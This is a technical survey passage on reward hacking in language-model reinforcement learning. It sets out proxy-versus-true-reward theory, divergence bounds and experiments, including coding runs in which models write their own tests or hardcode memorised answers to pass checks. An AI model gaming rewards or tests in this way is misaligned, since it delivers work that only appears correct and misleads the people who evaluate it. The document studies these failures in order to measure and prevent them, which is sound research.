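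The researchers also tried comparing the policy before and after a single gradient step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. At first the step hardly changed the policy. By the time the policy did change, the learned value function and reward model already scored the new behaviour higher. Accurate labels of true reward would solve only the second problem, which comes from training the evaluator alongside the policy. Longer forecasts worked better because training the copies for more steps widens the difference between them without adding noise to the score.

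Longer forecasts are also less likely to match what the run does next. The copies and the real learner train on different random batches, and the real learner keeps collecting new data. A forecast can therefore show that a transition would probably lead to hacking, but not what the next few updates will do.

### The direction of the proxy gradient

One can also ask whether a small step along the proxy gradient would raise or lower the true return. If ∇P and ∇T are the gradients of the two returns with respect to the model's weights, a step of size η along ∇P changes the true return by approximately

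η × (∇P · ∇T).

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The rewards are directionally hackable at a policy if the inner product is negative. Estimating it requires rollouts from that policy with both proxy and true scores. A clearly positive estimate refutes the claim that the rewards are directionally hackable at that policy.

This definition covers only the direction of change that proxy training favours, whereas the gradient proof of the open-set theorem covers every direction. The inner product of the earlier gradients (1, 2) and (1, 3) is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, which is positive, so a small step along the proxy gradient raises both returns.

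For exponential reweighting, the calculation is even simpler. Let π(y) be the probability of output y, r(y) its proxy reward and t(y) its true reward. When η increases slightly, the probability of y changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − P), so outputs with above-average proxy reward become more common. The true return therefore changes at the rate

Σ π(y) × (r(y) − P) × t(y),

which is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. It is positive if outputs with above-average proxy reward also tend to have above-average true reward.

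At checkpoint 1, the proxy return is 1, so the covariance is (−1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1)/3 = +1/3. At checkpoint 3, it is about −0.16. Early in training, long answers mostly replace refusals, which improves the true return. Once refusals are rare, long answers mostly replace short ones, which lowers the true return. The covariance is zero when the true return peaks.

The size of the covariance is hard to interpret on its own because it approaches zero for any proxy as the policy settles on one output. Dividing it by the variance of the proxy reward gives the change in true return for each unit of proxy return gained. This ratio is 0.5 at checkpoint 1, 0.16 at checkpoint 2 and −0.41 at checkpoint 3. A developer who measured it at the first two checkpoints would see the benefit of further training shrink before any inversion appeared. This would be a reason for caution, but it would not prove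 that the ratio will turn negative.

With several prompts, one has to calculate the covariance separately for each prompt and then average the results, because training can't move probability from one prompt to another. Suppose the two answers to a hard prompt have proxy rewards of 0 and 1 and true rewards of 1 and 0, and the two answers to an easy prompt have proxy rewards of 10 and 11 and true rewards of 11 and 10. If all four answers are equally common, the covariance within each prompt is −0.25, so training on the proxy lowers the true return. Pooling the answers gives a covariance of +24.75, because both rewards are much higher on the easy prompt.

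Whether the true return rises or falls also depends on the training algorithm. At checkpoint 3, steepest ascent through the visit counts would raise the true return, because at first it would replace only refusals with long answers. Exponential reweighting from the same policy lowers the true return. A claim about the direction of the change therefore has to specify the update rule as well as the policy and the rewards.

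### Large steps, rare outputs and noise

The first-order estimate is reliable only for small steps. At checkpoint 1, the covariance of +1/3 predicts that going directly to checkpoint 4 will raise the true return by 0.46, but the true return is unchanged. For a step to checkpoint 5, the estimate predicts a gain of 0.77, but the true return falls by 0.16.

Another weakness of small steps is that each one can look safe while training makes a harmful output more common. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, suppose the fourth output, which exploits the scorer (proxy reward 3, true reward −10), starts with a probability of one in a million. It lowers the initial covariance of about 1 by only 0.00002. The initial estimate is therefore correct about the next step, but it does not predict the outcome of the whole run. The true return first rises from 1.33 to about 2.98, then falls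 towards −10 as the fourth output's probability approaches 1.

Sampling noise can also hide the sign of the covariance. At checkpoint 3, an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the covariance of −0.16. It takes about 94 rollouts to reduce the standard error to half the size of the covariance. Refusals cause much of the noise. They make up only 8% of the outputs, but each one raises the estimate sharply because it scores low on both rewards, so the estimate varies with the number of refusals in the sample.

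For a language model's weights, the proxy and true gradients each have billions of entries and have to be estimated from rollouts. If both estimates use the same rollouts, their inner product includes terms that multiply each rollout's contribution to one gradient by its contribution to the other, which biases the result. Estimating the proxy gradient from half of the rollouts and the true gradient from the other half removes this bias, although the result can still be noisy.

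Finally, the training update may not follow the proxy gradient. Language-model training commonly uses optimisers that rescale the gradient for each weight and carry over part of earlier updates. Training code may also limit large changes or add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Replacing η∇P with the difference in weights between two saved policies accounts for all of this. The inner product of that difference with ∇T estimates the effect of the update that took place. It does not cover an update that the developer is still planning, for which the batch is not yet known.

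### Recent measurements of update directions

Few experiments have measured the inner product of the proxy and true gradients, but some recent work has measured other properties of updates during reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems that contained a loophole and compared this run with a clean one. At checkpoints 20 and 80, they calculated how each weight matrix had changed since the start of training and extracted the dominant direction of that change. In the clean run, the directions at the two checkpoints had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity was below 0.1 in some layers.

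The researchers then restricted training to directions taken from a short period of supervised training on clean data. After two passes through the training problems, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0 for ordinary training. They describe the work as preliminary. They measured whether the direction of change stayed the same, not whether it raised or lowered the true return. In the example with true rewards 0, 3 and 1, each output's log-probability changes in proportion to its proxy reward throughout training, up to a shared constant, so the direction stays the same while the true return rises and then falls.

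Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the length of the proxy gradient instead of its direction. On a summarisation task, they compared it with the policy's sharpness, or how much the proxy return could fall after small random changes to the weights. They also measured how badly the proxy reward model predicted a gold model's preferences between the current policy's outputs. They periodically reset the model the policy had to stay close to. After each reset, the gradient length jumped and then fell, and the other two measures fell with it.

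In another experiment, a language model graded answers to maths problems, and the gradient norm increased as the policy began to exploit the grader. With a penalty on large gradient norms, a policy with 1.5 billion weights reached 67.8% test accuracy, compared with 1.9% without any regularisation and 37.5% before training.

The length of a gradient does not determine whether following it improves or harms the true return. Ackermann and colleagues warn that penalising gradient length could favour policies at a flat but wrong maximum of the proxy, although they did not observe this. The example with three outputs has such a maximum. The variance of the proxy reward is the rate at which exponential reweighting raises the proxy return, and it falls from 0.67 to 0.39 between checkpoints 1 and 3. It approaches zero as the model settles on long answers, so the gradient would shrink while the true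 return fell from 1.43 towards 1.

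## Definitions based on a reference policy and a limit on change

The definitions so far cover either all policies or only those in or near a single run. A developer who plans further training needs a claim about policies that don't exist yet. To keep that claim manageable, the developer can choose a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and consider only policies within some distance of it.

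### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies. A designer who rewards average speed in a traffic simulator has ordinary human driving in mind, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The definition requires only that the two rewards agree on such behaviour. A proxy is correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero for actions sampled from the reference policy. A policy optimised for a correlated proxy is reward hacking if

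T(optimised policy) < T(reference policy).

The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises the proxy return meets this condition.

For the model that starts with equal probabilities of a refusal, a short answer and a long answer, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, r is 0.33 if the true rewards are 0, 3 and 1. Always giving the long answer lowers the true return from 1.33 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the true rewards are instead 0, 1 and 3, r is 0.98 and the same policy raises the true return to 3, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense, although it is under the worst-case definition.

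Under this threshold, a run can improve and then lose those gains without counting as hacking. With true rewards of 0, 3 and 1, the run in the previous section peaked at 1.43 and was back at 1.33 by checkpoint 4, so only its later checkpoints count as hacking. The choice of reference also matters because the two rewards are negatively correlated at checkpoint 3. If that checkpoint were the reference, the proxy would not qualify as a correlated proxy.

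A high r can be misleading when there are several prompts. In the earlier example with a hard and an easy prompt, the proxy gave the worse answer to each prompt a higher reward than the better one, but r is 0.98 because both the proxy and true rewards are much higher on the easy prompt. Subtracting each reward's average on each prompt gives r = −1. This correction doesn't change the difference in return between any two policies, so the results below also hold for the corrected r.

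Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned proxy with a small average error on the reference policy's outputs is highly correlated with the true reward. If the mean squared error on those outputs is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation r is at least 0.8.

### The lower bound on true return

The bound uses standard-deviation units. The proxy gain, g, is the rise in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward among the reference policy's actions. The true gain is defined the same way, using the true reward.

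The bound also needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. With visit counts scaled to sum to 1, the chi-squared divergence is

D = Σ (new visit count − reference visit count)² / (reference visit count).

Dividing by the reference count makes D large when a policy often does something the reference policy rarely does. If a policy always gives the same output, D is 2 when the reference policy gives that output a third of the time and 999,999 when it gives it one time in a million.

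For every policy that avoids actions the reference policy never takes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × D)).

The proof subtracts r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √D. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

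Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

This follows from splitting the standardised true reward into r times the proxy reward and a part uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r × g. The policy change has length √D and its component in the proxy's direction is g, so the component in all other directions has length √(D − g²). In the worst case, the uncorrelated part of the true reward falls as fast as possible along that remaining component.

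For r = 0.8 and g = 1, the two formulas give:

| Divergence D | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |
| 20 | −2.10 | −1.82 |

The same proxy gain guarantees an improvement at D = 2 but allows a loss at D = 5. Both formulas change sign at D = g²/(1 − r²), so using the sharper one changes the size of the guarantee but not its sign.

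The condition for a guaranteed improvement, g/√D > √(1 − r²), closely resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and the right side is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. The main difference is that r weights each output by how often the reference policy produces it. Labelled reference rollouts are therefore the right data for estimating r, but a poor basis for estimating the projected angle.

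The distance term also accounts for exploits that barely affect the correlation. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the proxy gave one worthless output a score of 2 and was otherwise correct. If the reference policy gives all outputs equally often, r is 0.99. A policy that always gives the worthless output has D = 999, and the worst-case formula gives a maximum loss of 0.5, which equals the policy's actual loss.

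If the reference policy gives every action some probability, the open-set theorem applies within any limit on D, as it does within other fixed distances. Only the size of the possible loss is therefore informative. If a policy within the limit has a proxy return at least as high as the reference policy's, its true return can be at most √((1 − r²) × D) standard deviations of true reward below the reference policy's, or 1.34 for r = 0.8 and D = 5. For an inversion between any two policies within the limit, the loss is at most twice that.

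### What reference rollouts can establish

To use the bound, a developer needs true labels only for the reference policy. Labelled reference rollouts give r. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 rollouts estimate an r of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.01. The developer can estimate g from proxy scores alone, using outputs from both policies. For a language model, D follows from the probabilities that the two policies assign to the new policy's outputs. If the bound is clearly positive, the developer can conclude that the new policy beats the reference policy without labelling any of the new policy's outputs.

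But estimates of D can be far too low. Suppose the new policy gives some output 0.1% of the time and the reference policy gives it once in a trillion times. This output alone adds a million to D, but 100 rollouts from the new policy have a 90% chance of missing it.

Liu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of actions the reference policy never takes, which could be arbitrarily bad. The theorem excludes policies that take such actions, but ordinary training doesn't. For a language model, outputs too rare to appear in the log cause much the same problem. Suppose the earlier example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, also had a fourth output with a probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −10,000. A log of 100,000 rollouts would probably miss it, and the r estimated from that log would then be 0.98.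 The actual r would be about 0.12, because this one output causes nearly all the variance in the true reward.

Knowing the range of the true reward removes most of this uncertainty. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million output hardly affects r unless the true reward has almost no variance. A limit of D = 5 also keeps the output's probability below about 0.22%, so it can lower the true return by at most about 0.002.

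Reference rollouts can show that a claimed value of r is wrong, but not that a proxy is unhackable, because hackability concerns a policy that maximises the proxy and may behave quite differently from the reference policy. A negative bound doesn't confirm hacking. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both returns but the bound is never positive. To find out whether a particular trained policy is hacking, one has to label its rollouts and compare its true return with the reference policy's. If the measured true gain is clearly below the bound, at least one of the estimates of r, g and D must be wrong.

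For long outputs, the bound is usually too weak to help. D is at least exp(KL) − 1, where KL is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. If the KL divergence is 5 nats (units based on natural logarithms), D is at least 147. With r = 0.8, the bound is then positive only if the proxy return has risen by more than 7.3 standard deviations. Even with r = 0.99, the rise must be more than 1.7 standard deviations.

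### Experiments with divergence penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. Three were the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, but with the insulin task changed so that health was the true reward and the proxy favoured low cost. In the fourth, a chat model had a small reward model as its proxy reward and a larger one as its true reward. The fifth was a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes but can make every tomato look watered by standing in a sprinkler.

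In all five, the proxy had a positive correlation with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone ended with a lower true return than the reference policy's. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They compared the usual KL penalty on the probabilities of actions with a penalty on √D, which they estimated by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. These are the median true returns over five runs:

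| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
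| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty on visit counts beat the reference policy in every task. Those trained with the KL penalty on actions barely beat it in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than it in the insulin task. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a chat model that answers one prompt, the distance between two policies is the same whether it is measured on action probabilities or visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to diverge for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

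The results support penalising change, but they are weaker evidence that chi-squared is a better penalty than KL. For the chat model, the difference of 0.13 between the two is smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty (0.27). In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer couldn't have identified without true labels. A higher true return also doesn't show that the bound was positive, since a policy can do much better than its worst case.

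### How KL limits admit rare outputs

Language-model projects usually control KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates what it costs to make a rare kind of output common. If the reference policy gives outputs of this kind with total probability p, a policy that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of at least

ln(1/p).

For p = one in a million, that is 13.8 nats. Raising the probability only to q costs at least

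q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is 6.2 nats for q = 50%.

A limit of K nats therefore allows a policy that always gives an output whose probability under the reference policy is exp(−K). Huang and colleagues note that an output of probability p takes 1/p rollouts on average to appear, so this output would take exp(K) rollouts of the reference policy. That number grows tenfold with every 2.3 nats, from about 150 rollouts for a limit of 5 nats to about 22,000 for 10 nats.

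Chi-squared limits restrict rare outputs much more tightly than KL limits do. Every policy with D ≤ 5 has a KL divergence of at most ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. But a KL limit of 1.8 nats alone would allow the probability of the one-in-a-million output to rise to about 16%, compared with 0.22% under the chi-squared limit.

### Policies that training actually reaches

The reachable set contains the policies that a given method could produce from a given starting policy within a given budget. If the training code enforces a divergence limit, every reachable policy lies within it, but most policies within the limit may be unreachable. A divergence penalty doesn't enforce a limit, because a large enough gain in proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence.

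Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, can hack far less often than its KL divergence from that policy would allow. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper limit on this divergence of ln N − 1 + 1/N, or 8.2 nats for N = 10,000. If the reference policy produces a hack once in a million answers, some policy within 8.2 nats of it produces that hack about 64% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so at most 1% of the time, because the hack must first appear among the 10,000 samples.

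The gap is also large in the example with true rewards of 0, 3 and 1. Exponential reweighting reaches its peak true return of 1.43 at 0.11 nats from the reference policy. Another policy within the same distance produces 43% refusals, 13% short answers and 44% long answers. Its proxy return of 1.01 is slightly above the reference policy's, but its true return is only 0.83. Exponential reweighting never reaches this policy. Similarly, a measured curve of true reward against KL divergence describes the policies on one path, not all policies within the same distance.

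Real training can also produce more hacking than an ideal optimiser would. Suppose the reference policy's programs pass a faulty test honestly 10% of the time and by cheating 1% of the time. Dymetman proves that with a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal KL-penalised policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs as the penalty shrinks. That restricted policy keeps the ten-to-one ratio of honest passes to cheats, so about 91% of its programs would pass honestly and 9% would cheat. Its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 2.2 nats. A policy that always cheats gets the same proxy return, but its divergence is at least 4.6 nats.

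An ideal optimiser would avoid the always-cheating policy, but Dymetman argues that actual training with a weak penalty tends to settle on a few passing outputs. In a toy experiment with nine valid sequences, a small model put 99.3% of its probability on one of them. That model was too simple to represent the ideal policy, but a model that could represent it also collapsed under a weak penalty. If the output that training settled on were a cheat, the true return would be close to zero.

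In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how far common methods fall short of the ideal policy. They trained a model with 1 billion weights to summarise posts and one with 7 billion to answer safely. At each KL divergence they tested, PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum, while best-of-N came close to it. These results concern the proxy reward used for training, and an optimiser that gains less of it per nat doesn't necessarily do less damage to the true return.

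### Proxy error under a KL penalty

With a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, the ideal policy is the one that exponential reweighting reaches at η = 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it to compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward. The error in an output's proxy reward multiplies the output's weight by an extra factor of

exp(error/λ).

An overestimate of 1 multiplies the output's weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

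A small change in the penalty can therefore have a large effect. Return to the true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, with a fourth output that has a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −10:

| Penalty λ | Probability of the fourth output | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | −10.0 |

Some projects periodically replace the reference policy with the latest policy. Huang and colleagues recommend this because it can prevent training from stalling. But if training reaches the optimum both before and after a reset, one reset at λ = 0.1 gives the same policy as λ = 0.05 without a reset. With repeated resets, the penalty looks strong at every stage while the total change keeps growing, so distance must be measured from the original reference policy.

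Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss from using a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error on reference outputs. The constant depends on λ and can be enormous. The fourth output adds only 0.00017 to the mean squared error, yet it determines the result at λ = 0.05. Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that grows with optimisation strength β:

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × error²)).

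The average is over reference outputs. As β approaches 0, this becomes the mean squared error, which is about 0.33 in the example. At β = 1 it is about 155, almost entirely because of the fourth output. The difference can't be detected from a sample that doesn't include this output.

Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. They leave systematic bias to future work. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

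The same paper gives a method for predicting the ideal policy's gain from reference outputs before training. The method reweights each output by exp(proxy reward/λ), and it can also predict the true return if the outputs are labelled with their true reward. In the experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of λ needed more. The experiments used the same reward for training and evaluation, so they don't show how well the method predicts a loss of true return. In the example, 100,000 labelled reference rollouts would probably miss the fourth output, and at λ = 0.05 the method would then predict a true return of about 3 instead of −10.

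## Experiments: how much reward hacking varies between training runs

Reweighting reference outputs predicts what an ideal optimiser would do with a proxy. An actual run also depends on chance, because it can reinforce only the outputs it happens to sample. Two runs with the same settings may therefore differ in whether and when they hack.

### From one run to a distribution over runs

The suggestion of Skalse and colleagues to weight inversions by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them requires a probability for each sequence of policies. A training recipe supplies these probabilities. Once a developer has fixed the starting model, the data order, the algorithm and the settings, including the number of steps, the remaining randomness gives each possible sequence of checkpoints a probability. The expected drop of the recipe is then

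Σ (probability of a sequence) × (realised drop in that sequence).

Another quantity to estimate is the share of runs whose realised drop exceeds some margin. Suppose three out of ten runs have realised drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the other seven have none. The estimated expected drop is 0.07, and an estimated 30% of runs lose more than 0.05. It would be hard to maintain that at most 5% of the recipe's runs lose that much, because three or more such runs out of ten would then occur no more than about 1% of the time. Both estimates require labelled checkpoints from several runs.

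This definition excludes inversions that training would never reach, but each result applies only to one recipe. A longer run needs its own estimate, because extending a run can raise its realised drop but never lower it. The 19.3% rate from Karwowski and colleagues is measured across randomly generated proxies, not repeated runs of one recipe.

Sampling alone can make runs differ in whether they learn to reward hack. Suppose a starting model produces a hack once in 100,000 rollouts, and training amplifies the hack as soon as it appears. By step 100, about 23% of runs with 256 rollouts per step will have sampled the hack, compared with about 64% of runs with 1,024.

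### Onset times in 325 coding runs

In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues measured how much reward hacking varies between training runs, using 325 coding runs of 33 recipes that took about 9,000 GPU hours. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was that the model could write its own tests. The recipes differed in model size (0.6 or 4 billion parameters), prompt order, learning rate, number of rollouts per prompt and strength of the KL penalty. Each random shuffle of the prompts counts as a separate recipe, so repeated runs of a recipe differ mainly in the outputs they sample.

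The researchers recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. If a run never reaches half, they set its onset to the last step.

In Deng and colleagues' runs, a model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less, although they cite earlier work in which the initial hacking rate was informative. Changing the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts also moved the onset, even with the same starting model. More rollouts per prompt could make the onset earlier, which would make sense if training has to sample a rare hack before it can reinforce it.

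### How the simulator works

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset without training the model. It ignores the model's weights and tracks only three probabilities for each prompt: that an output is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. A simulation has four steps:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt many times (1,024 times for the loophole with self-written tests), which gives the initial probabilities.
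2. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for the current step and randomly draws outputs of the three kinds.
3. It converts each output's reward into a relative score, by subtracting the average reward for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO, the algorithm used in the real runs, scores rollouts in the same way.
4. It uses these scores to update the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the current batch, and returns to step 2.

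The relative score gives a hack more influence when honest solutions are rare. Suppose one of 16 programs for a prompt is a hack that earns a reward of 3.5, and the other 15 compile but fail, earning 0.5 each. The hack's relative score is about 3.9. If eight of the other programs instead solve the problem honestly and also earn 3.5, the hack's relative score falls to about 0.9, the same as that of each honest solution.

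Step 4 depends on how much a hack on one prompt makes hacks on another more likely. With 992 prompts there are almost a million pairs of prompts, so the simulator represents each prompt by a few short lists of numbers and calculates the effects from them. Deng and colleagues choose these numbers to make the behaviour in a set of real reference runs as likely as possible under the simulator. They can then simulate a new recipe on an ordinary processor as often as they like.

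The learned effects also show which prompts spread hacking. In the environment with printed examples, the programs that passed only the examples were at first often honest but wrong attempts, and hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate. The program that Deng and colleagues show for the highest-ranked prompt returns memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. A count of early hacks would be a poor predictor of the shift to hardcoding, because it weights every hack equally.

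### How well past runs predict new ones

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight recipes, with 100 simulated runs per recipe. They also trained the larger model ten times under each recipe and randomly split these runs into two groups of five, using one group to predict the other as a comparison with the simulator. The table gives the average error in the median onset over 100 such splits.

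| Recipe for the larger model | Error of five real runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| First random order | 17% | 13% |
| Second random order | 28% | 14% |
| Most hacked prompts first | 27% | 8% |
| Most hacked prompts last | 45% | 18% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40% | 19% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22% | 8% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

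Both groups of five runs come from the same recipe, so the error in the middle column measures how much chance affects the onset. It would be zero if the recipe determined the onset exactly. Five real runs also did not reliably show which recipes hack sooner. The rank correlation between their median onsets and those of the held-out runs was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. For the simulator it was 0.85.

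A simulator can beat five real runs here because the median of five runs is noisy, while 100 simulated runs average out most of the simulator's randomness. The result doesn't show that simulation would beat a large number of real runs. Simulation also takes much less compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours in total, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49.

The error for the lower learning rate is probably zero because most of those runs never reached the onset and all received the last step as their value. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 26.9% for five real runs and 12.9% for the simulator.

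A cautious developer would care more about unusually early onsets than about the median. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs reach the onset, using a loss that penalises predictions four times as heavily for being too late as for being too early. The simulator's loss was only slightly lower than that of five real runs (0.079 against 0.083), and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

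Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders that should delay hacking. In real training, the median onset under these orders came 96.6% later on average than under four standard ones, and the accuracy of honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Putting easy prompts first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard prompts are left for later, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. A later onset is useful if training stops before it, but it doesn't show that a longer run would avoid hacking.

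### Why an onset is not a realised drop

The simulator can learn only about hacks that someone can already detect. Its predictions also cover only one environment and one pool of prompts, and all the error rates above are for the loophole with self-written tests. Both models are small and belong to the same family, and the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights, so larger models or full training may behave differently.

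More basically, the onset doesn't measure lost true return, partly because some of the programs labelled as hacks work. Suppose 30% of programs work at step 100 and none are hacks. At step 200, 60% are hacks, but half of these also solve the problem, and another 10% of all programs solve it without hacking. The run has passed the onset, yet the share of working programs has risen from 30% to 40%.

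A run's true pass rate can also fall a lot without the run reaching the onset. If honest solutions fall from 50% to 20% of programs while hacks that don't solve the problem rise from zero to 45%, the share of programs with full proxy reward rises from 50% to 65%, but the true pass rate falls by 30 points. The onset is also sensitive to the batch, because a single step with 16 unusually hackable prompts can push the hacking rate above half.

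Deng and colleagues plan to release the saved programs. Anyone could then run the hidden tests on them and estimate a realised drop for each of the 325 runs, although the prompts change from step to step and the estimates would be noisy.

### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Some older experiments measure a stand-in for true return directly, using learned reward models instead of tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence.

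In most settings the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d × (α − β × d);
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The starting model's score is set to zero. α is the initial benefit and β is the damage that grows with distance, and both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With best-of-n, the score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 148 samples. The gain disappears only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence.

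Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting the original results. Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That finding rests on only two policy sizes.

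The decline also rules out the possibility that the proxy score is just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If it were, optimisation would raise the gold score by a constant fraction of the rise in the proxy score, or one half if the gold score and the noise had equal variances. The gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the proxy score is unreliable.

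A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to early stopping, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted the results of these methods with about half the error of a quadratic curve. But the paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones, so the result depends on GPT-4's judgement.

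Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of outputs follow a normal distribution, the best of n random outputs is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M outputs, so it can't help a policy do better than picking the best of those. A KL limit of K imposes a similar bound. Ignoring an adjustment for how far data on one prompt helps with another, the largest possible gain is therefore about

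√(2 × min(K, ln M)) standard deviations.

On this account, a developer should raise the KL limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and a straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, so that result hardly distinguishes the two. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they fall, because the proxy in its proof equals the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy further can't lower the true return on average.

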